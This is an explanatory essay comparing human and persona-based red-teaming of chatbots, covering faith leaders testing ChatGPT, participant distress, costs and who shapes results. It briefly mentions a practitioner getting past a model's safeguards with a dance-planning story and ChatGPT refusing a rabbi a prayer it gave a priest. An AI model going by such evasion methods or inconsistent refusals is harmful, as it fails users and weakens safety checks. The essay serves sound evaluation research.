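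A simpler explanation for the link with editing may be that each edit is another chance to succeed. Suppose every edited prompt has a 40% chance of success, whoever writes it. Someone who makes three edits will average 1.2 successes, and someone who makes nine will average 3.6, even though neither is more skilled. The session also lasted only half an hour, so time spent writing personas left less time for editing.

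One person's result can matter a lot in a sample this small, and the result for one practitioner, P03, is unclear. The paper says that P03 had no successful attacks, but elsewhere it describes P03 getting past the model's safeguards with a story about planning a dance.

The fixed order also meant that practitioners had practised for 20 minutes and seen a list of attack styles before they reached the personas, so the study can't separate the effect of personas from that of practice. Deng and colleagues recruited people because they worked in AI evaluation, so the study is better evidence about professional red teamers than about lived experience.

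### Recruiting people for what they have lived through

In *Red teaming with faith leaders*, Lutz and Weyl (2026) recruited people for their experience instead. They invited four Jewish, three Muslim and four Christian leaders from the Seattle area to spend a day at Microsoft Research testing ChatGPT, running on GPT-5. Between them, the 11 leaders tried 738 prompts across 126 scenarios.

The organisers had suggested sorting scenarios into harmless and malicious ones. The leaders objected that people often have mixed motives. In their work, they meet congregants who sincerely believe something dangerous, and abusers who want religious approval for controlling a partner. They therefore tested requests that a search for obviously criminal prompts would probably miss, such as asking whether a religion allows a parent to discipline a child.

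Working in mixed teams also helped. In one team, ChatGPT offered prayer to a priest but refused a rabbi. One refusal could be chance, so this is a good case for automated testing. A label-swap test with hundreds of requests from each speaker would show whether the difference persists.

Lutz and Weyl did something similar with the leaders' wider concerns. They turned workshop prompts into 671 test prompts, sent them to GPT-4o, and scored the responses with Microsoft's standard filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only 13% of the responses scored above zero on any filter. The filters did not flag a response to someone who was maxing out credit cards to prepare for the rapture, when some Christians believe the faithful will be taken up to heaven.

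The result shows that the filters screened for different things than the leaders did. This doesn't mean the filters missed harm in the other 87%, since many of the prompts were ordinary questions about theology and the leaders had found ChatGPT's responses better than they expected.

Lutz and Weyl then wrote four new scoring rules based on the leaders' concerns. By these rules, only 46.9% of responses acknowledged the user's faith, and 22.7% directed the user to other people for help. Whether leaving out religion is harmful depends partly on one's values. A grieving believer might feel ignored, while a secular counsellor might think the response appropriately neutral. The leaders' experience helped them notice the omission, but it does not settle whether the omission is harmful.

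The evidence also has limits. One researcher chose the test prompts and checked each scoring rule on 30 responses. Nobody asked ordinary red teamers to spend a day on religious topics, so we don't know how many of the same problems they would have found.

### What it costs to involve people

Human testing is slow. Weidinger and colleagues' project took 3,236 hours, or about 23 minutes per conversation, split almost equally between attacking and rating. Kim and colleagues paid each participant $38, or about $9 per attempted attack, although the payment also covered surveys and an interview. Lutz and Weyl's automated test cost less than $30 in total, or under 5 cents per prompt. None of these figures includes the researchers' time.

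Distress is a more serious problem. In the Korean study, participants rated their distress before and after 45 minutes of testing. On average, it rose by 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and had a lower opinion of their group's standing, though their own self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers found the reactions of five of the 20 worrying enough to recommend follow-up support.

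One man whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of using his own experiences to try to make ChatGPT call him inferior. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from being the target and how much from reading unpleasant text. It also did not follow up with participants, so we don't know how long the effects lasted.

Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt proud of helping to protect others. One said that "these wounds have to accumulate for AI to become more ethically robust". That may be a generous reason to volunteer, but a company should not rely on it when a persona could do the same job.

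Protecting participants also affects who takes part. Kim and colleagues screened applicants for signs of trauma and excluded seven. This was clearly right, but some of those seven may have known the most about the harm under study.

#### A few recruits are not a group

Eleven faith leaders can't speak for all believers, and three Muslim leaders can't speak for all Muslims. None of the 11 refused to use chatbots, and eight were men. A small team can still find common problems. Suppose that 10% of night carers have run into a particular fault. If a developer picks 11 carers at random, the chance that at least one of them has met it is

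1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 69%

If only 3% have met it, the chance falls to 28%. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the real chances could be higher or lower. Even Weidinger and colleagues, with 313 participants, could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned.

#### Who decides what happens next?

People can test an AI system without having any say in how it is developed. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They drew on 26 interviews and observations at three public red-teaming events, and found that the events taught people how AI systems fail but let them evaluate only finished systems, not shape ones still in development.

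The faith leaders were in a similar position. They named the harms, but the researchers wrote the scoring rules, and OpenAI could ignore the results. The leaders received meals and learning materials instead of pay, partly because many clergy cannot accept payment. Lutz and Weyl acknowledge that the leaders did not own the process, but they see the cheap, open-source audit as a partial remedy because a community could run one without a company's invitation.

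Having a token carer on a testing team may be worse than having none if the developer then advertises the chatbot as tested by carers. It would be fairer to pay carers, tell them what changed because of their findings, and consult them early enough that they can change the chatbot's purpose.

### Three ways to divide the work

A developer can use generated personas alone, have group members write or review the personas, or have members test the system themselves.

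| | Personas alone | Personas written or reviewed by members | Members testing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use | Repeating a known test many times | Correcting details and adding real situations | Finding unexpected problems and judging responses |
| Main weakness | May repeat outsiders' ideas | The model still writes the prompts | Slow, costly and sometimes distressing |
| Evidence | Automated experiments, with mixed results for ordinary users | No direct test on attack prompts | Real discoveries, but few fair comparisons with outsiders |

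Personas alone are enough when the developer already knows what question to test. For example, a label-swap test may need thousands of nearly identical requests, which volunteers shouldn't have to write.

For high-stakes subjects, Deng and colleagues recommend the middle option, in which someone with standing in the community reviews a persona and ideally helps to write it. Reviewers mostly react to what is on the page, so they are less likely to supply what is missing. A carer who reviews Grace's file might cross out a sentimental line about why she loves her work, while a carer who helps to write it could add that the medicine trolley is locked at night and a colleague upstairs has the only key.

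Either way, the model may still leave out the new details or turn them into a cliché, so it would help if carers read a sample of the generated prompts as well as the persona file. They might edit the prompts, as practitioners already do, though they would correct the voice and the situation instead of looking for a better trick.

In direct testing, a person can react to the chatbot's response, which neither kind of persona file allows. If the chatbot tells a carer to ask the pharmacist, she can say that the pharmacy is shut until nine and see what it suggests next.

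If a developer has only a few hours of carers' time, the studies suggest using it at the beginning and end of testing. Carers could first describe situations from recent shifts, which a model could turn into many prompts and run. Carers could then read a selection of the responses, including some that the automated judge had passed. Weidinger and colleagues found a difference between members and outsiders in judging responses but not in attacking, so the attacks are the easiest part to automate.
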